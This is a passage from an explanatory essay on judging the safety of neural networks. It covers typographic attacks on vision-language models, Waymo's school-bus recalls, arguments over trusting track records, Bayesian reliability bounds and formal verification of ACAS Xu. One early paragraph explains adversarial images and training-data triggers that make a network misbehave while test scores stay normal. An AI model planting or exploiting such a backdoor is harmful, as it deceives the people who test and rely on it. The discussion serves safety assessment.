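All these networks are old, but newer models are still vulnerable to written labels. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words attached and tested many vision-language models on them. The words substantially reduced accuracy. Larger systems had the same fault because they reused the image-processing part of models like CLIP, although a larger language model behind that part reduced the damage. The fault was therefore still present four years after researchers had identified and explained it. Developers have since released newer models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

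People can also cause failures deliberately. An attacker can search for small changes to an image that reverse a network's answer. Images altered in this way almost never arise by chance, so a test drawn from the operational profile will almost never include them. Someone who can tamper with the training data may also plant a trigger, a chosen pattern that makes the network misbehave when it appears, while the network performs normally on inputs without it. The test score then measures the normal behaviour correctly but does not show that the trigger exists.

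### Waymo and the school buses

Driving systems in service still fail in unusual conditions. Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers another recall, over cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones. The most complete public evidence is about an earlier fault, which made the cars drive past stopped school buses.

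Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to children getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from the news and opened an investigation in October. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

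The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and by 20 November it had documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

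Waymo gave its diagnosis in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to stop the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This feature was harmless until a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. Waymo does not state in the filing whether the changed predictor was a neural network, so the case is best read as a failure of a system that contains learned components, and not as proof of a fault inside one.

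Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company decided on a software change on 30 October, installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The filing links twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, but does not explain the rest of Austin's 19. It reports no collisions. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta in a count that starts in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. If any of them happened before the release, the cars were also making the same mistake for another reason.

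Violations continued after the change. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the Austin district as reporting a twentieth citation by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

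Most incidents came after the repair, but this is weaker evidence against the repair than it seems. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards was probably several times longer. The fleet was also driving more miles each week, and people were watching more closely for violations. A rate of incidents per encounter with a school bus would settle the matter, but NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog report on the agency's filing.

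### What the crash record could not show

When reporters asked about the school buses, Waymo cited its low overall rate of crashes with injuries. That rate was accurate, but it could not have revealed the fault, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anybody adds nothing to a count of crashes. From mid-September to mid-November the fleet drove about 18 million miles and, at its usual rate, would have had about twelve crashes with injuries. If a car had also struck a child beside a bus, the rate for those weeks would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, still less than a fifth of the human benchmark.

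The rate per mile is low partly because stopped school buses are a small part of driving. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, says in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better around them than human drivers. Both claims may be true. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass stopped buses more than 7,000 times a year, while Waymo had two dozen violations in a few months. But comparing them requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and Waymo has not published that figure.

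Austin's police compare repeat citations instead. About 98 per cent of drivers cited in the autumn term did not receive a second citation, while Waymo received 24. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does, but the failures are also distributed differently. Seven thousand human violations come from thousands of people with separate habits, whereas every Waymo car on the same release runs the same software. As with network B in haze, a low average failure rate conceals a situation in which the whole fleet can make the same mistake.

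### Checking a repair

If nobody had known why the cars moved off, counting citations would have been the only way to verify the repair. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week. To be 95 per cent confident that a change had cut this rate by at least nine-tenths, an observer would need nearly eighteen weeks of school (about 3/0.17) without a citation. A short trial cannot replace those weeks. If the cars met even two thousand stopped buses a week, they were failing about once in 1,200 encounters, which is too many to stage in an afternoon. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for four hours of tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that, according to the district's transportation director, two or three more violations followed.

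A diagnosis allows a much quicker check. Engineers who know that the cars moved off to avoid blocking the bus can replay the recorded incidents with the new software and see whether it still gives that aim priority. They can also vary the scene in ways that should provoke the old behaviour. Waymo reports that it validated the change successfully but does not describe how. The change may well have removed the fault Waymo described, because at least one of the later violations had another cause.

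*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the violation on 12 January. The car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Because the wrong answer came from a person, neither a change to the feature for priority vehicles nor a complete account of a neural network could have prevented the violation.

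So a repair can succeed against the known cause while the dangerous behaviour continues. Engineers can replay incidents to check whether the known cause is gone, and count violations to check whether the behaviour has stopped. Waymo's count has improved a good deal. If there were indeed no citations in the roughly twenty school weeks between April and early November 2026, and if the cars met stopped buses at least as often as before, the rate is probably below a tenth of what it was in the autumn of 2025. But the violation in March came four months after the recall repair, so the improvement may be due more to later changes. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), the agency wants to establish the causes behind the later reports as well as whether the update worked.

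An operator can limit the harm before anyone knows the cause by not driving in the conditions where the failures happen. On 20 November the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic laws. He adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Neither measure requires knowledge of the software, but a company that understands the fault can suspend less of its service.

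### Would better tests have been enough?

Advocates of testing can reasonably reply that observation exposed, or could have exposed, every fault in these cases. Images from a third hospital revealed the pneumonia shortcut, distorted photographs revealed differences among the 50 classifiers, and a paper label was enough to make CLIP misclassify an object. Cameras on school buses recorded the errors of Waymo's cars. These advocates conclude that engineers should test better by sorting results by condition, deliberately adding rare conditions, and repeating the whole set of tests for every release. Engineers can already do all this without new science.

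The cases also give only limited support to mechanistic interpretability. Zech and colleagues found the shortcut by changing the data. Waymo's engineers found the fault by analysing events on the road, in software whose parts had known purposes. CLIP was the only case in which anyone looked at a network's internal features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers sympathetic to the field, still lists when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem, and includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

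The reply leaves open how a tester knows when the list of tests is complete. If ten conditions matter to the runway network, such as haze, sun angle and surface water, and each has five settings, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. Showing that the network fails on fewer than 1 per cent of images in each combination takes about 300 images without a failure, or almost three billion in all. Testers usually reduce the number by covering every pair of settings, which takes only a few dozen combinations. This finds any fault that depends on two conditions, but it can miss one that needs haze, a low sun and a wet runway together. It also assumes that the ten conditions are the right ones. Someone listing conditions for CLIP in 2020 would have had little reason to include handwriting on fruit.

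## Whether a proven record needs an explanation behind it

Nobody can list every condition that might make a neural network fail. The same is true of medicines and people, yet hospitals and airlines rely on both. Several philosophers conclude that a good enough record can justify trust in a network even if nobody understands how it works.

### The case for trusting the record

Durán and Jongsma defend this view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), an article on medical AI. They hold that a doctor may trust an output if the process behind it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, checks that results hold up when conditions vary, the history of earlier systems, and expert judgement, none of which requires following the network's calculations.

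*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) compares neural networks with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although researchers are unsure why it works. London also thinks medicine has suffered from too much faith in explanations, because a plausible theory of a disease can make doctors slow to check whether the treatment does more good than harm. By this reasoning, an engineer is better off with only a flight record for the runway network than with only a convincing explanation of how it finds corners.

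Krishnan questions the goal of interpretability in *Against Interpretability* (2020). As Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher report in *What is Interpretability?* (2020), she objects that searching for a definition of interpretability reduces every problem with opaque networks to making them transparent, when other solutions may exist. An airline worried about misplaced runway corners may get correct ones more cheaply by comparing the calculated position with satellite navigation than by studying the network's features.

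Erasmus and colleagues also argue that every output of a network already has an explanation, however complex the network is. Anyone with the weights and the image can derive the four corners by arithmetic. Complexity only makes the explanation harder to understand, so people who call for explainable networks are asking for an explanation that a person can use. Many people assume that the most accurate networks are the hardest to explain, and that nobody can judge whether an unexplained network deserves trust. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, because together these assumptions imply that greater accuracy makes a network harder to trust, although accuracy ought to count in its favour.

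We can't fully explain how people make decisions either. An examiner licenses a pilot after watching the pilot fly, without inspecting the pilot's brain, so it seems unreasonable to demand more of a network. Waiting for an explanation can also cause harm. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had roughly 840 more crashes with injuries than its cars did. If the company had kept its cars off the road until somebody could explain every network in them, many of those additional crashes would have happened.

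### A true explanation that hid mistakes

Explanations do not always help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, including the weight it gave to each feature of an apartment, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the predictions were practically the same. For a few unusual apartments, the model was badly wrong.

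Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. Participants who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

The explanation in this experiment was complete and correct, so a better explanation method would not have removed the problem. But the participants were members of the public making quick estimates, which is a different task from studying a network for months before it enters service, as engineers do. Other kinds of explanation have helped users. Kästner and Crook report that LIME, a program that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one output, helped people tell better classifiers from worse ones. A maker who wants credit for an explanation should therefore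 have to show that it helps the intended reader find errors.

### How far medicines and pilots resemble networks

The comparison with medicines works best where the benefit is large and appears soon. If a drug relieves pain in 60 per cent of patients and a dummy pill in 30 per cent, a few hundred patients are enough to establish the difference. Measuring rare harms takes far more. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug for a year and it kills none of them. By the 3/λ rule, we can then claim a death rate below one per thousand patients a year. That upper limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Doctors can accept this because the drug reduces the dangers of the illness itself.

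Results from one group of patients also carry over to others because human bodies work in much the same way. Separately trained networks lack this similarity, as the 50 image classifiers showed by performing unevenly on pixelated photographs. One network's record is therefore weak evidence about another network. Copies of a single network are more alike than any two patients, but a fault in one copy is present in all of them.

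The comparison with pilots leaves out the prior knowledge and safeguards that support a pilot's licence, none of which come with a new network. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying for a full licence. If those hours contained no dangerous mistake, the 3/λ rule would support a claim of fewer than two such mistakes per thousand hours, which no airline would accept as the whole case for safety. Examiners can rely on so short a record because they already know how people fail, for example by getting tired or misjudging height at night. They also know from generations of earlier pilots how well a flying test predicts later performance. Doctors check each candidate's eyesight and heart, and an examiner asks the candidate to explain procedures. Airlines also put two pilots in the cockpit, who will not usually make the same mistake at the same moment.

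The comparisons still fit systems with modest targets, quick feedback and stable conditions. A hospital can compare a network's readings of retinal photographs with specialists' readings for a few thousand patients, provided that it later learns the true diagnoses, keeps the network unchanged and uses the same type of camera. Slow vehicles in restricted places may also qualify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that driverless vehicles on farms and industrial sites may face much less stringent requirements than cars. If one failure per thousand miles is acceptable there, about 3,000 miles without a failure are enough to show that the vehicle meets the target, and the maker doesn't need to explain how the network works.

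### Putting a number on knowledge

For stricter targets, an engineer can combine the record with what is known about the system. In 1998, Bertolino and Strigini described two extreme positions on critical software. People who hold the "statistical" position require inference from realistic testing or operation, while those who hold the "perfectionist" position require convincing signs that the software has no defects. Because the two groups state their requirements in different terms, their claims cannot be compared directly. Littlewood linked the two positions with the idea of "possibly perfect" software, which Rushby reviews in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). An assessor who cannot be certain that software is free of faults may still be able to give a probability that it is.

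Let p be the probability an engineer assigns, before any testing, to the claim that a certain kind of dangerous failure cannot happen. For the runway network, the failure might be misplacing a corner because the runway is wet. If p is 0.9, the engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the network has a fault that can cause this failure. Such a fault would cause failures at some unknown rate of q per hour.

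The system now runs for n hours without such a failure. A system without the fault was certain to do this, while a system with the fault had a chance of e^(−qn). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the fault is present falls from 1−p to

(1−p)e^(−qn) / (p + (1−p)e^(−qn))

Multiplying this by q gives the expected failure rate, which is the average over the two possibilities. Nobody knows q, so a cautious engineer uses whichever value gives the worst answer:

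expected rate ≤ maximum over q of (1−p)q·e^(−qn) / (p + (1−p)e^(−qn))

Suppose p is 0.9 and n is 10⁵ hours, which a hundred test units could run in six weeks. If q is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the test was very unlikely to reveal the fault, but a fault that rare would cause few failures, and the expected rate is about 10⁻⁸. If q is 10⁻⁴, the test would almost certainly have revealed the fault, so the clean run nearly rules it out and the expected rate is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The expected rate is highest when q is about 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, close to one failure per test length. The test had about a 35 per cent chance of missing such a fault. After the clean run, the probability that it is present is just under 4 per cent, and the expected rate is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

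| Belief p that the fault is absent | Highest expected rate after 10⁵ clean hours | Clean hours needed for an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 280 million |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 39 million |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 million |
| 0.999 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 370,000 |
| 0.9999 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 37,000 |

When the doubt 1−p is small, the worst value of q is almost exactly 1/n, and the formula reduces to about 0.37(1−p)/n. Cutting the doubt to a tenth therefore has the same effect as testing for ten times as long. An observer who finds every failure rate equally plausible would expect a rate of 1/n, and so would need a billion hours without a failure to reach 10⁻⁹, which is an impossible amount of testing. With p at 0.9, the engineer needs 39 million. The engineer can reach 10⁻⁹ with only 10⁵ hours, but only if the doubt is no more than about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or one chance in 3,700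 of being wrong about the fault.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, then calculates with the complete set of beliefs that fits them and gives the least favourable answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) explains that partial beliefs have to be enough because an expert may be able to say "I am 99 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵", but can rarely give a probability for every other possible value.

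They also considered whether such an expert could err on the side of caution by claiming only 10⁻³ and then treating that figure as certain. Without test results, the remaining 1 per cent of doubt might concern a system that fails every time, so the expected failure probability could be slightly over 0.01, about ten times the supposedly cautious claim. Failure-free tests lower this worst-case figure, because a system that failed every time would have failed the first test.

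### How certifiers may already reason this way

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose an answer to Rushby's earlier question of why more evidence of correctness should justify a lower failure rate. The extra objectives for the most critical software make a certifier more confident that the software has no dangerous fault, and software without such a fault will not cause a catastrophe on any number of flights. If the probability that it has no such fault is 0.99, the chance that it never causes a catastrophe is at least 99 per cent, however long the aircraft type stays in service. That may be enough to say that a catastrophic failure is not expected in the life of the fleet, although nobody has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

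Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that few people would want to board an aircraft if the certifier were only 90 per cent sure that its software was fault-free and the software, if faulty, would fail on one flight in a hundred. The certifier therefore also needs some flights without failure. They calculated the worst-case chance that a system with such a record will run for as long again without failing. If p is the probability, judged before any flights, that the software is fault-free, this chance is about 83 per cent for p of 0.5 and about 97 per cent for p of 0.9. The nearly ignorant observer in Littlewood and Strigini's earlier calculation could give only even odds. As the period of prediction grows, the worst-case chance falls towards p but never below it.

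Flight tests are far too short to cover the whole life of a fleet, but a certifier can begin by predicting a shorter period. Suppose p is 0.99, the aircraft has made 1,000 test flights without a failure, and the first few aircraft will make 10,000 flights in six months. The worst-case chance that they make those flights without a failure is 99.3 per cent. If they do, the certifier has 11,000 failure-free flights as evidence, and the worst-case chance that the next 20,000 will also be failure-free is 99.6 per cent. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping. They offered it as a theory of how certification works and proposed to test it, for instance by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of flawed requirements.

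The first passengers bear the most uncertainty under this scheme, so a good value of p matters most at the start. The scheme also assumes that the software stays the same.

### Fewer miles for a car, and what an update costs

RAND assumed nothing about the cars beforehand when it calculated its figure of 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues recalculated it for a company that is 90 per cent sure, before road testing, that its cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the company needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. It needs fewer miles because 90 per cent amounts to odds of 9 to 1 and 95 per cent to odds of 19 to 1, so the miles only have to roughly double the odds. A company that starts out 10 per cent sure must raise its odds 171-fold, which takes 476 million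 miles, more than RAND's figure.

The same method can be used to calculate how many more miles a company needs to drive after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the company's strong initial belief was about the old version and does not automatically apply to the new one. Understanding the mechanism could greatly reduce this driving, because an engineer who knew which computations the update had changed would have better grounds for being 99 per cent sure.

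A single occurrence of the failure undermines an argument of this kind, because the assessor can no longer believe that the system is free of it and, if cautious, has to assume that q may be high. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as a merit, since a maker whose supposedly faultless product fails would normally withdraw it, find the fault and start a new argument. But after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' cautious company would need 79 billion miles to show that its cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, compared with about five billion under the conventional calculation.

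### Assumptions that only look cautious

An assessor can be less cautious than intended. Strigini and Povyakalo describe one who assumes that, if the system has a fault, every probability of failure per use between zero and one is equally likely. This seems cautious because it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average. But a few successes then rule out most of the high values, so confidence grows too quickly. If p, the prior probability that the system has no fault, is 0.9, then after 1,000 successful uses the assessor would expect a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The true worst case is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 350 times higher.

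Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst-case beliefs depend on the evidence, the statistical model and the claim, so no single assumption is safest for every purpose. An assessor who finds the least favourable beliefs for the expected failure rate cannot reuse them to calculate the chance that the system will survive another year.

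The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful for images taken moments apart. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues thought that dependence would probably matter little when failures are rare or absent, though they called for more study. However, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that more successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence if the prior evidence is weak and the tests may be related. A reliable network would get ten thousand images in a row right, but a poor one might too if all the images came from the same sunny approach. An assessor who cannot rule out that the network is poor and the images are too alike may find this explanation more plausible as the run grows longer.

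Poor records can also mislead assessors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by letting the car drive into danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. To complete the log in this example, someone must also decide what would have happened without the intervention, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary.

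### Who could justify a value of p

All the calculations depend on p, and experts have found it hard to put numbers on their confidence. Bishop and colleagues recall that when British regulators accepted 10⁻³ for the Sizewell B protection system, it was unclear how confident the assessors were in that figure or how confident they needed to be.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. A maker may have produced many similar products by the same process, all of which proved free of dangerous faults. Or the maker may know what share of faults its checks usually catch and roughly how many faults to expect before those checks. Both arguments need a record of their own. To be 95 per cent sure that at most one product in ten contains a dangerous fault, an assessor needs 29 comparable products without one. To support the doubt of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ in the worked example, the assessor would need about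 11,000. There aren't that many comparable flight-critical networks, so counting products instead of hours still leaves the strictest targets out of reach.

Even 29 faultless products may be hard to find, because long service never proves that a product has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest supporting a belief that the failure rate is extremely low instead of zero. This weaker claim is often the more suitable one for a neural network anyway. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) developed the idea of a probability of perfection for systems simple enough that they might be perfect, and few people would say that a large image network might be. Zhao, Banks and colleagues add that a classifier will unavoidably make some errors when people themselves disagree about the right label. They propose using evidence from each stage of development, including data collection, training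 and verification, to support a belief that the error rate is below some small value. Turning that evidence into a number is still a largely unsolved problem.

An investigation of the mechanism could supply p for a particular fault. Suppose an assessor thinks the runway network is as likely as not to depend on some shortcut. The assessor then applies a method that finds such shortcuts nine times out of ten and never reports one that isn't there, and it finds nothing. The assessor's probability that the shortcut is absent rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Researchers could justify the figure of nine in ten by planting shortcuts in other networks and counting how many the method finds. They would need 29 successes in a row, on networks and shortcuts similar to the real ones. The assessor would then have enough for the second row of the table, though not for 10⁻⁹ after 10⁵ hours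 of testing.

That result would apply only to the one shortcut. The total rate of dangerous failures is the sum over all classes, including those nobody has thought of, and knowing that the network handles wet runways correctly doesn't reduce the rate of failures in haze. If the assessor knows nothing specific about the other classes and assumes that every rate is equally plausible before testing, the 10⁵ hours without a failure still leave an expected rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Partial knowledge of a mechanism can therefore settle a specific doubt without much changing the estimate of the overall failure rate.

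The value of p need not come from understanding the mechanism. It can also be supported by a mathematical proof, or by Durán and Jongsma's evidence of a reliable process if the process has a good enough history. The calculation therefore shows that a certifier with a short record and a strict target must know something besides the record, but not that the certifier must understand the network. Littlewood and Strigini judged in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the strictest targets for complex software.

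Zhao and colleagues would base the assessor's strongest beliefs on parts of the system outside the network. A driverless car can carry a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, which its makers may be able to build without machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods, and it is simple enough that a high value of p might be credible. If it prevents accidents whenever the network errs, the assessor can be confident in the car's safety while knowing very little about the network.

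## Proving properties and limiting damage without explaining the network

A simple safety subsystem reduces what an assessor has to know about a network. A mathematical proof of how the network behaves over a whole range of inputs can do the same. An assessor can use either without finding out which features the network computes, but somebody has to state precisely what counts as dangerous behaviour.

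### How a verifier proves a property

In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes the network's weights, a set of inputs and a property the output should have, and looks for a proof that the property holds for every input in the set. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the property. It may also run out of time. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof, and complete if it also always reaches a correct answer.

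A network with two neurons, adapted from their example, is enough to show the method. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1. The neurons compute

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and the output is a + b. Suppose the output is a steering command in degrees, and an engineer wants proof that it never exceeds 2.5.

The verifier first bounds each neuron separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for b, so the output is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because a reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and b only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 on the same input.

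To keep track of which inputs produce which values, the verifier places a straight line above each neuron. When h lies between −2 and 2, max(0, h) is never greater than h/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

a + b ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which brings the bound down from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem into cases:

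- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, a is zero and the output is just b, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero, a equals x₁ + x₂, and the line above b still gives a bound of 3. The verifier therefore splits this case again. When b is zero, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. When b equals x₁ − x₂, the output is 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

The output is at most 2 in every case, so the verifier has proved the property for infinitely many inputs. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 1.5 degrees, the last case would have given a counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the output is 2.

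This method is called branch and bound. A network with n neurons of this kind can have up to 2ⁿ cases, but good bounds settle many of them together, as when the first case above needed no second split. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so there is no known way to avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The proof above did not depend on what a and b stand for, though knowing what the neurons represent can shorten some proofs.

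### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers had stored the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, they trained 45 small networks, which take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores each advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

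| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
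| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

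Of the 171 combinations of network and property, the verifier proved that the property held in 130, found a counterexample in 36, and left 5 unresolved. The listed running times add up to about ten days. Testers had previously run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters could rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

The counterexamples needed interpretation. Thirty-five violated the same property, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the property was at fault. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and retraining was meant to correct it.

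Even the successful proofs covered only the advisories. To prove that an aircraft following them avoids a collision, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

### Larger networks, smaller sets of inputs

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Eleven took part in 2026, when the organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The selection below compares the size of the networks with the range of inputs each proof must cover.

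| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The whole state of the system, described by 2 to 6 numbers | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 of its range | 200 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera position or angle, for example by 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 100 |
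| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Between one and all of its 150,528 pixel values | 18 |

A proof for the control tasks covers every state the system can be in, while a proof for images covers tiny changes to particular pictures. The runway network takes images of the same width and height as VGG-16, but its design is closer to the vision transformers, which also divide an image into patches. The competition's two transformers have only two or three layers because their designers kept them small enough to verify. They classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so even a complete set of proofs would not make either fit for use.

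On each benchmark, the competition gives the best tool 100 points, whether it solved every problem or only a few more than its rivals, so a score is not the share of problems solved. The problems are also not typical. For the transformers, the proposers removed images that a basic method could verify easily and those for which an attack quickly found a counterexample. The 2017 success rate of 97 per cent on ACAS Xu applies only to small networks with five inputs.

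A verifier is also a program and may contain mistakes. The competition's organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, give 10 for a right one, and include problems with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples. Such checks matter more now that AI models write verifiers too. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool in second place, with Claude Code over two months. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs treat numbers as exact while the computer running the network rounds them. When an output is very close to the limit a property sets, two programs running the same network may disagree about whether the input is a counterexample. A proof therefore leaves some doubt, though often much less than a test would.

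### What nobody can write down

Researchers could state the ACAS Xu properties mathematically because the network's inputs are physical measurements. The requirement "turn away from an intruder at this range" becomes limits on five numbers and a comparison between scores. Engineers can't translate "recognise every pedestrian" this way, because nobody can say which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A program that could decide this for every image would already be the pedestrian detector they wanted.

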